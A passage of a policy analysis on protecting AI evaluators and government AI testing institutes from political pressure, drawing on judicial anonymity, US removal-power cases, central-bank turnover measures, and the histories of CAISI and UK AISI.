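The number of threats fell in the 2024 financial year and rose in 2025, but we can't tell from this whether the act worked. Someone can threaten a judge by email without knowing where the judge lives, and other things changed in those years too. The act hasn't hidden every address. Bloomberg Government's *US Marshals Deployments Strain Court Resources as Threats Rise* reported that dozens of judges had received pizzas they hadn't ordered, sent to show them that the senders knew where they lived.

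### Anonymous judges and panels

Colombia used anonymous judges for drug and terrorism cases from 1991 to 1999, and Peru used them for terrorism and treason cases from 1992 to 1997. In Peru the judges sat behind one-way glass and spoke through equipment that disguised their voices. A defendant who doesn't know the judge's identity can't point out that the judge has a conflict of interest or a grudge. In 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru* that trials by anonymous judges violated the right to a fair hearing.

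Peru later pardoned hundreds of people whom its courts had wrongly imprisoned for terrorism. Anonymity was only part of the problem, because defense lawyers also couldn't question the police and soldiers who had gathered the evidence. Anonymity didn't always keep judges safe, either. In September 1992, gunmen in Medellín killed Myriam Rocío Vélez, one of Colombia's anonymous judges, and her bodyguards. There is therefore better evidence of the harm these programs did to defendants than of how many judges they saved.

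Anonymity would do less harm in AI evaluation than in criminal trials, since nobody goes to prison because of an evaluator's finding. An institute could publish its methods and results in full but withhold the testers' names, as long as someone independent checked the testers for conflicts of interest.

A panel could also spread responsibility for a finding, so an attacker would have to influence several people. But *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can manipulate a committee at no cost if they can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. Suppose a company wants a favorable decision from a panel of three, and each member would give up $10,000 to prevent it. The company promises each member $10,001 for a vote in its favor if that vote is decisive, and $1 if it isn't. Whatever the other two do, each member comes out $1 ahead by voting for the company. All three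 do, so no single vote is decisive and the company pays $3 in total.

This trick fails if members care about voting honestly as well as about the result, or if the company can't learn how each person voted. Secret votes should therefore make a panel harder to pressure, though they also make it harder to hold a careless member to account.

An attacker who knows the votes can also start with the most vulnerable members. The five judges on the ICC's Afghanistan panel ruled unanimously, but the United States at first sanctioned only two, from Uganda and Peru. The Ugandan judge, Solomy Balungi Bossa, told interviewers she thought the United States had chosen them because their countries have less influence.

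### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

The best-documented legal pressure on critics of AI companies comes from a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation.

One subpoena went to Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had supported SB 53, California's law on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reprints Calvin's account of a sheriff's deputy knocking on the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The subpoena asked for all his private communications about SB 53. Another went to Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' practices and had published a 50-page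 report on OpenAI. Futurism reported that Johnston told an interviewer OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee and congressional office his group had spoken to, and what the former employees had been told.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had ties to competitors. He also said that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

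Kwon's explanation is reasonable for questions about who funded the groups, especially Encode, which had taken a side in the case. It is less convincing for a demand to see private messages about a state law. OpenAI's motive is disputed, but a subpoena can discourage critics even if the sender doesn't intend it to. A one-person organization that receives one must find a lawyer, search its records and worry about exposing people who spoke to it in confidence. Current and former employees may then be less willing to talk to the next investigator.

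These groups mostly campaign or monitor companies rather than test models, but an evaluator who published an unwelcome finding could receive a similar demand. A legal defense fund would lower the cost of responding. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund has offered such help to climate researchers since 2011. In the model, a fund reduces *p*, the harm an official suffers by refusing, and it might also deter people from starting weak cases. Both benefits are plausible, but neither has been measured, and a person with a fund's support could still spend months on a case.

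### A safe harbor for outside researchers

Researchers who test an AI system without the company's permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. They often have to get around a model's safeguards to find out whether it will help with a dangerous task, and companies' terms of service forbid this. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) notes that companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws. People who look for flaws in ordinary software are better protected, including by companies' promises not to sue, established rules for reporting flaws, and protections from the Justice Department.

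In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a similar "safe harbor" for AI. A company would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test its systems in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find.

Stanford HAI researchers reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a security company that connects businesses with outside testers, introduced a voluntary standard safe harbor for AI research. In its coverage, CyberScoop noted that frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over their own security research programs.

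Companies have a legitimate reason to hesitate to offer researchers a safe harbor, since a criminal who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research. They could ask researchers to register their plans in advance, but a company that decides who is acting in good faith can still exclude its critics. A university or another outside body could make that decision instead. Even then, a safe harbor would bind only the company that offered it, and a rival company or a government could still take the researcher to court.

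## What happened when governments dismissed legally protected officials?

Governments can usually dismiss their own officials, so they seldom need to threaten them. The director of a government AI institute normally works in the executive branch, like inspectors, statisticians and regulators, and so has weaker protection than a judge. Legislatures have still tried to protect many such officials from dismissal. Since January 2025 President Trump has dismissed dozens of them, and the lawsuits that followed show how well each kind of protection worked.

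### Inspectors general

Inspectors general look for waste, fraud and abuse inside American federal agencies. The president may remove one for almost any reason, but the law requires him to tell Congress 30 days in advance and give "detailed and case-specific reasons". Congress began requiring this detail in 2022. In 2020, Trump had removed inspectors general after telling Congress little more than that he had lost confidence in them.

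On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general at once without notifying Congress. AccessWDUN (2025) reported that each received the same two-sentence email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason, and that only two inspectors general of cabinet agencies kept their jobs.

Eight of the 17 sued. According to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025), Judge Ana Reyes found in September 2025 that the president had obviously broken the law. She refused to reinstate them because he could notify Congress, wait 30 days and dismiss them again, so in her view they had lost only a month in office. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that she refused both a temporary and a permanent order. She put off deciding whether the government owed them back pay.

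By then the Senate had started to confirm replacements. The new inspector general for Veterans Affairs had been a senior adviser to the head of that department. The president had also replaced the acting inspector general at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into staff cuts.

With thirty days' notice of dismissal, an AI evaluator might finish a report or brief legislators. The inspectors general got neither the time nor an explanation, because the court would not reverse dismissals made without notice.

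### The Bureau of Labor Statistics

The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term "unless sooner removed", and the president needs no reason to remove the commissioner. The Senate confirmed Erika McEntarfer, an economist, to the post by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024. On August 1, 2025, the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Trump ordered her dismissal the same day, saying without evidence that the figures were rigged, and she did not return to the post.

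Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said Trump wanted his own people at the bureau to make the numbers more reliable. The bureau routinely revises its estimates as late replies arrive from employers, though large revisions are a fair reason to examine its methods. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. He explained that commissioners see the job figures only after the staff have finished them.

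This division of labor may have protected the figures better than the commissioner's term protected her. The next monthly report was even less favorable to the White House, with 22,000 new jobs in August and a revised estimate for June showing a loss of 13,000. One report can't rule out slower damage, since a new commissioner could change the methods or drive experienced staff away. The Senate's power to approve commissioners also gave critics a chance to oppose a replacement. The White House withdrew its first nominee, E.J. Antoni of the conservative Heritage Foundation, after even some conservative economists objected to him.

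In early 2007, Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, the career statistician in charge of the consumer price index. The economist Alberto Cavallo later collected prices from supermarkets' websites and found that they rose by more than 20% a year between 2007 and 2011, while the official index rose by about 8%. A new government brought Bevacqua back in December 2015, but she lost the job again two months later in a dispute over how soon to publish a new index. Cavallo could expose the false figures because supermarket prices were public, but outsiders would find it much harder to check a government's claims about an unreleased AI model.

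### Trump v. Slaughter

A for-cause removal rule, which allows an official to be dismissed only for stated reasons such as misconduct, goes further than a notice requirement. The members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices and monopolies, had this protection. The president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a rule the Supreme Court upheld in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

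Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025. His administration argued that the legal limits on removing commissioners were unconstitutional. Lower courts reinstated her, but the Supreme Court suspended the reinstatement that September. On June 29, 2026, it ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the Court's reasoning. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president. Officials who exercise that power do so on the president's behalf, and the president can't control how they use it without being free to dismiss them. The Court said executive power includes writing rules that bind companies, deciding cases within an agency and suing in the government's name, all of which the FTC does.

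The Court ruled only on the FTC. Fortune (2026) reported more broadly that presidents could now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the central bank, which is probably right for agencies that resemble the FTC. The Court left open whether its ruling applies to specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court, and did not address "inferior officers", who work under a department head or another senior official.

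### Trump v. Cook

The same day, the Court allowed Lisa Cook to stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". Trump had tried to dismiss Cook in August 2025, accusing her of committing mortgage fraud before she took office, which she denies. He had also been pressing the bank to lower interest rates.

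The government argued that courts could not review the president's view of what counts as cause, and that cause includes any concern about an official's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. The Court rejected both arguments by 5 votes to 4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Before removing a governor, the president must tell her what she is accused of and let her answer, though an exchange of documents may be enough. Courts can review the removal, and they can keep her in office during the review if she is likely to win and meets the other usual conditions.

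The Court didn't fully define "cause". It called for a substantial threshold that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. It did not decide whether the allegations against Cook would meet that threshold.

The majority justified treating the Federal Reserve differently by pointing to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the country's founders had kept largely free of political control. Justice Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between this ruling and the one against Slaughter. The three justices who dissented in Slaughter's case asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. An AI institute would struggle to claim the same exemption because the founders set up no comparable institute to test dangerous machines for the government.

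The ruling left the president free to try again with a proper procedure, and *Trump tries again to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (Tucker and Wiseman, 2026) reported in August that he was doing so. The White House sent Cook the allegations and asked for a reply. Her lawyers' answer included documents in which she had called the property in question a second home (Axios, *Fed governor Lisa Cook*, 2026).

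The White House then set up a three-member committee to recommend whether there was cause to dismiss Cook. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) identifies the members as Trump's choice for labor secretary, an official he had appointed to lead another agency, and Hassett. Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision the president had already made. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the hearing date as December 14, 2026. Cook has said she won't attend without major changes.

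Cook's protection has therefore kept her in office for more than 15 months since the president first tried to remove her. But NOTUS's *Supreme Court Blocks Trump’s Attempt to Fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* reports that she had more than $1.3 million in legal and security expenses in 2025. Few AI evaluators could pay that, so a similar legal right might not help them much unless someone else covered the cost.

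### Preventing a dismissal or making it costly

A protection prevents a dismissal only if the official keeps working while the courts decide whether the dismissal was lawful. Other protections make a dismissal more visible, or make it politically damaging or expensive for the government, but the official still leaves and can be replaced. The American cases differ sharply in whether the official kept working during the court case.

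| Official | Written protection | What the courts did | Did the official stay or return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 inspectors general | 30 days' notice to Congress, with detailed reasons | Found a violation in a case brought by eight of them, but refused reinstatement | The court did not return them to office |
| Commissioner of Labor Statistics | Four-year term, but no limit on the reasons for removal | Made no ruling | No |
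| FTC commissioner Slaughter | Removal only for stated reasons | Reinstated her at first, then struck down the protection | Only temporarily |
| Federal Reserve governor Cook | 14-year term and removal only for cause | Upheld the protection and required notice and a hearing | Stayed in office |
| Register of Copyrights Perlmutter | Appointment by the Librarian of Congress | Refused to reinstate her at first, then let her work during the case | Returned after about four months |

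Shira Perlmutter's work was closer to AI evaluation than that of the other officials. As Register of Copyrights, she heads the US Copyright Office. In May 2025 the office published a report questioning whether AI companies could always train their models on copyrighted works without permission, and the White House dismissed her the next day. The timing suggests that the report was the reason but doesn't prove it. She argues that only the Librarian of Congress, who appoints the register, can remove her, so she has not needed to show that the president lacked a good reason. A trial judge at first refused to reinstate her, but an appeals court let her return to work in September 2025 while the case continued. The Supreme Court declined to suspend that order, but said that this was not a ruling on the merits.

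Earlier, the Court had refused to let members of two other agencies keep working while they challenged their dismissals. It judged that the government faced a greater risk of harm if a removed officer kept using executive power than the officer faced from temporarily losing the job. This comparison leaves out the public, who may lose an independent decision-maker. Justice Jackson argued in Cook's case that the public does not benefit if a president can intimidate members of the Federal Reserve.

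Career staff may now have more secure jobs than the people who lead them. The administration has dismissed some civil servants by citing Article II of the Constitution, which describes the president's powers. In October 2026, Wagner (2026, *Judge*) reported District Judge Jesse Furman's ruling that such firings violate both civil service law and the separation of powers. The question isn't settled. In June, the full Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit took the rare step of agreeing to hear another challenge (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*).

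As of December 2026, for-cause removal rules can still protect Federal Reserve governors, at least until a president follows the required procedure and convinces a court that there is cause. They probably can't protect members of a commission that regulates AI companies. The law is less clear for a director who only tests models and publishes the results. That job might fall outside the core of executive power because the director doesn't impose rules on anyone, but no court has ruled on such a case since June.

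Congress has other ways to limit a president's control. According to the Congressional Research Service, it could require the Senate to approve more appointments, or require a minimum number of members or a supermajority before a commission can act. These rules resemble the shared powers that seemed to help courts in authoritarian states. But they could stop the agency from working. A president who wants less oversight might leave a commission with too few members to act.

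### The case for control by elected leaders

Voters can't dismiss a regulator whose agency harms them. They can punish the president at the next election, but that is fair only if the president could have stopped the harm. Chief Justice Roberts made this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*, writing that officials who can be removed remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". In the passage quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, he added that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions but may not "foist" them on the president. In a work also titled *Trump v. Slaughter*, Smith (2026) supports the ruling and stresses that it applies to presidents of any party.

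There is a strong argument for being able to dismiss the leaders of an AI regulator that could block the release of a model. Such a regulator might delay a valuable medical tool by being too cautious, or approve a dangerous system because it had adopted the company's outlook. If nobody could remove its leaders, the public would have to live with the mistake until their terms ended. Elected leaders also have to balance AI risks against other goals, such as economic growth and national defense, and expertise in testing doesn't give anyone a special right to make that choice.

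The dissenting justices answered that the Constitution contains no general rule about removing officials and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had expected presidents to control them. Congress can take the powers back, but a president would probably veto the bill.

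Accountability is a weaker reason to let presidents dismiss officials who report facts, as McEntarfer did, than officials who regulate. Voters need honest job figures to judge a president's economic record, so a president who can punish the official who produces them may become less accountable. The same is true of an AI institute's findings if the president has promised that AI is safe. Still, evaluators make some choices that depend partly on values, such as which dangers to study first. Elected leaders have a good claim to influence those choices and to decide how to respond to a result, but a much weaker claim to change the result.

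### Measuring independence by counting departures

Economists have studied the independence of central banks for decades, because politicians are often tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the resulting inflation for later. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared 72 countries using two kinds of measure. One was an index of formal independence that scored 16 features of each central bank's law from 0 to 1. The features covered the governor's appointment, term and dismissal, who sets policy, the bank's official goals, and limits on lending to the government. The limits on lending made up half of the score and the rules about the governor only a fifth.

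One measure of a central bank's actual independence is the turnover rate of its governors, which is the number of times the governor changed divided by the number of years observed. Türkiye's central bank changed governors six times from the start of 2015 to the end of 2024, a rate of 0.6 a year, or one change every 1.7 years on average. The Federal Reserve changed its chair once in the same decade, a rate of 0.1.

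A turnover rate above about 0.25 a year means that governors typically serve for less than a four-year election cycle, so most governments get to choose their own. Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence predicted inflation in industrial countries, while turnover predicted it in developing ones. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) found that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation without measurably worse growth.

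High turnover may partly result from inflation, since a government may blame the governor when prices rise. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2008) found that high inflation made a governor's replacement more likely. Türkiye is a clearer example of political pressure. In March 2021, its president dismissed Naci Ağbal two days after the bank raised its main interest rate from 17% to 19%. Inflation passed 80% the following year, although the global rise in energy prices contributed.

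Turnover rates can also miss political pressure. The Federal Reserve's rate would not reflect the attempts to remove Lisa Cook, because it counts only changes of chair and she is a board member. A very low rate may also mean that the head of the central bank always obeys the government, just as judges may stay in their posts for a long time by never offending a dictator.

The same calculation works for an AI institute. If an institute has changed directors three times in eight years, its turnover rate is 3/8, or about 0.38 changes a year, which is one every 2.7 years. If one of those directors left at the end of a fixed term and the other two left early, the rate of early departures is 2/8, or 0.25 a year.

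Such a short record is weak evidence by itself. If departures occur at random at a constant rate, three in eight years are consistent with a rate from about 0.08 to 1.1 a year (a 95% confidence interval), or an average tenure from 13 years down to 11 months. While an institute is young, the reasons and timing of each departure are therefore more informative than the rate. A director who leaves a week after publishing an unwelcome result deserves an investigation, while one who takes a university job after a quiet year is little cause for concern. Counting the departures of senior testers too would provide more data and might reveal pressure on an institute whose director never changes.

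## How independent is the United States government's AI testing center?

The US government's AI testing center has less protection in law than the officials whom President Trump dismissed in 2025, because Congress has never passed a law establishing it. The commerce secretary has renamed the center and changed its mission without a vote in Congress, and no statute gives its director a fixed term. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, nevertheless describes the center as "an independent division of the Commerce Department".

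Even the administration's allies see this as a weakness. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, complains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the center lacks a basis in statute and adequate funding.

### Three names in three years

President Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in October 2023 as part of an executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to their models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute stayed open.

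On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Robertson reported in *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* that its focus moved from general safety to national security risks and preventing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The center therefore tests American companies' models while also helping to protect those companies from foreign rules, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. In 2026 it became CAISSI. The last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

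The center's work has changed less than its name. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, told a House hearing covered by MeriTalk that the center had kept many of the same functions across administrations. He has sponsored a bill to establish it in law, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also supports establishing the center in law. A law would make it harder for a later president to abolish the center, but one that only confirmed the center's existence wouldn't stop anyone from dismissing its director or withholding its reports.

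### Who chooses and removes the director?

The Commerce Department formally chooses the center's director, but the White House reportedly overruled its choice in April 2026. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), attributed this account to anonymous sources. They said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting bitterly with the administration.

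The department gave a milder version, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It said it had picked Burns but chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. In both accounts, the government selected Burns and then quickly changed its mind. Only the anonymous sources say the White House was responsible and Anthropic was the reason.

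A government could reasonably worry about a former Anthropic employee judging Anthropic's models, but it could have kept Burns out of those evaluations, and his past employers were already known when the department picked him. He wasn't in the job long enough to produce an unwelcome finding, so that can't be why he lost it. If the anonymous accounts are right, though, his successors learned that a director could lose the job because of a quarrel between the White House and one AI company.

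Fall came from inside the Commerce Department, where he had been senior adviser to the deputy secretary. He had also run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned after about three months. The department confirmed his resignation to Axios on July 20 and said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as the center's acting director (*Scoop*, 2026). It didn't say why Fall had left. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official indicated his appointment had been interim from the outset.

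In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about the center and, citing press reports, said the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The public evidence is much weaker for Fall, because the department confirmed that he resigned and nobody has produced an account of him being forced out. In October, Fall joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, 2026), so he did not go straight to a company whose models he had tested.

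Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks of Fall's departure, but the center still didn't have one on November 8. By then the job had been vacant for longer than Fall had held it. Raman, the acting director, also runs the rest of NIST. He is in a weak position to resist the department, whatever his own views, because it can replace him at any time.

Director turnover at the center is alarmingly high by the measure economists use for central banks. Two directors left in just over ten months of 2026, a rate of about 2.3 a year. Without Burns, who may not have finished onboarding, the rate is 1.2. Averaged over the roughly three years since the center's founding, the two departures come to 0.67 a year, and any earlier ones would raise that figure. All three rates are well above the central-bank threshold of about 0.25.

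Two departures in three years are too few to estimate the departure rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 2.4 a year, so the circumstances of Burns's removal are more informative than the count.

### Who controls the money?

Congress gave the center $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It would also be about half of one percent of NIST's budget, which was $1.85 billion according to a letter from House members that the advocacy group ARI (2026) published.

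The center has a little more to spend than its appropriation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes the first half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology. A third of the year's money is therefore borrowed, and the center can't count on having it after the second year.

Federal employees earn at most about $250,000, far less than AI companies offer. At that salary, the center's $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Kratsios told Congress that the center needs more resources, partly to recruit experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. Obernolte's bill would provide $20 million a year. He thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment that would have raised the bill's funding to that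 level.

The center's small budget doesn't look like a punishment. It was already $10 million in the 2024 financial year, under Biden, and in 2026 legislators from both parties wanted to raise it. But a center this small depends heavily on companies volunteering things like model access and their engineers' time, and even a modest cut would hamper its work.

### Who controls access to the models?

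AI companies decide whether the center can test their unreleased models, because its agreements with them are voluntary. In May 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that the center had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the new agreements from its website. Transformer found no explanation for the removal, and Khanna asked for one in his letter.

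The department can also restrict these companies' exports. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, which in effect forced the company to withdraw them. It lifted the controls by the end of the month. A company might cooperate with the center to please the department, or it might limit the center's access for fear that an evaluation would become evidence for the next restriction.

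The center seems to have had little to do with the decision about Anthropic. Transformer reports that the center's staff apparently tested one of the models days before it went offline, and that Fall briefed officials or received briefings on what the models could do. But the outcome depended on a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) mentions Fall in a single line, as holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated at an international summit.

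In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate the repair of security flaws. The federal bodies it named did not include the center, according to Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story. The center may have had autonomy that summer but no influence.

The center can test some Chinese models without their developers' cooperation once the developers release the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. When it evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, before the weights were released, it could run only some of its tests of cyberattack skills because of how the model was hosted.

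### Who decides what the center publishes?

In June 2026 the administration reportedly ordered the center to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. The Wall Street Journal first reported the order on June 9, citing several people familiar with the matter, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). The order isn't public. The Associated Press later stated as fact that the center had stopped publishing its research, and the White House didn't answer its specific questions about the center.

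The center published two evaluations in July, so if there was a ban, it wasn't total. The table shows some of its publications before and after the reported order.

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with the UK institute) | Anthropic, United States |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China |
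| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China |
| *June 2026* | *Reported order to stop publishing* | |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | Moonshot, China |

The list isn't complete, but it suggests that the center was telling the public little about American models well before June. The center had finished more than 40 evaluations by May, so it had evidently kept most of its results private. The July evaluations still revealed something about American models by comparison. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

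There is a reasonable case for treating American models differently. A detailed report on an unreleased model's ability to break into computers might help attackers or reveal secrets the company shared in confidence. A report on a Chinese model that anyone can download gives away less and warns businesses about its flaws. But the policy also spares American companies embarrassment, and the available evidence can't show which motive mattered more.

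A week before the reported order, Trump signed an executive order that assigned a classified testing process to three other bodies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, doubts that CISA can do the job, because the administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

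Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, was among the first in Congress to object. In a June 26 letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked two White House officials to let the center keep publishing "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role, but argued that published findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In an August letter, Khanna asked for the specific justification for blocking the reports and set a deadline of September 1.

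Khanna also complained that the center had stopped reporting on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, although the administration's own AI plan of July 2025 had told it to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". The limited testing of Kimi K3 may explain the omission in that case, but it is less clear why other reports would have dropped the subject. Whoever decides which topics to leave out can influence what readers conclude, even without changing any results.

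The rules for testing are also secret. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. But in November the White House cyber office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what role the center has in it or what the companies have promised.

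### Reporting to the White House

On November 8, 2026, the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the conversations and asked for anonymity to protect people still working at the center. The Associated Press didn't name the office or say who made the request. In a statement, the White House neither confirmed nor denied the arrangement, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and ordered a report on AI's risks.

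Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads that force, Duster reported in October (*Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). In late November he also became interim head of the White House cyber office (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026). Nothing published so far establishes that the center's staff report to him. But he now leads several of the bodies involved in AI security, which makes them less likely to resist one another.

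No one has established that the White House, the Commerce Department or an AI company changed any of the center's findings, but critics told the Associated Press that findings could be altered or muted. The July evaluations are mildly reassuring. The report on GLM-5.2 published a result favorable to a Chinese company, that the model was potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The Kimi K3 results would also have been hard to alter quietly, because the British testers took part in the work. Neither example reveals much about the unpublished tests of American models, where a change would be most tempting and hardest to detect.

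An informal reporting line could let the White House influence the center without leaving much trace, whereas a written order would leave a document that Congress could demand. An official might ask the staff to delay a test, drop an awkward comparison or describe a danger more gently, and a tester who remembered what happened to Burns might agree. The administration also has a stake in the results because Trump asked AI companies in September to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. Evidence that they were policing themselves poorly would reflect badly on him too.

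Others think the center would benefit from being closer to the president, because it could gain prominence and perhaps money. The events of the summer give them a good argument. While the center was in NIST, away from the White House, the administration restricted a major company's models with little regard for the center's tests and gave the classified testing to other agencies. Staff who report to the White House can take findings directly to the people who make such decisions. Kratsios's support for a larger budget also suggests that at least some of the president's advisers want the center to succeed.

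Both accounts could be true. The center could gain a larger audience inside the government while losing some of its freedom to report unwelcome findings to that audience or the public. If it published a damaging result about an American model while the White House was praising the company that made it, that would be better evidence of independence than a bigger budget, because a government can fund an obedient tester generously.

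## How could a government AI institute be built to resist pressure?

UK AISI has far more money than the American center but just as little legal protection. The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers, but it is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has political and commercial interests.

### The British institute

No act of Parliament created UK AISI, so ministers can reshape it as they like. The technology secretary changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" by announcing it at a conference in Munich (Kyle, 2025). In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up its parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. Responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI moved there too (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026), so the institute's own department now promotes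 within government the technology that the institute checks for dangers.

Some of the institute's leaders also advise the politicians whom its findings might embarrass. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced. The AI minister thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country. Nothing suggests that she softened a finding, but anyone with both jobs has to judge the risks of a technology while helping to promote its growth.

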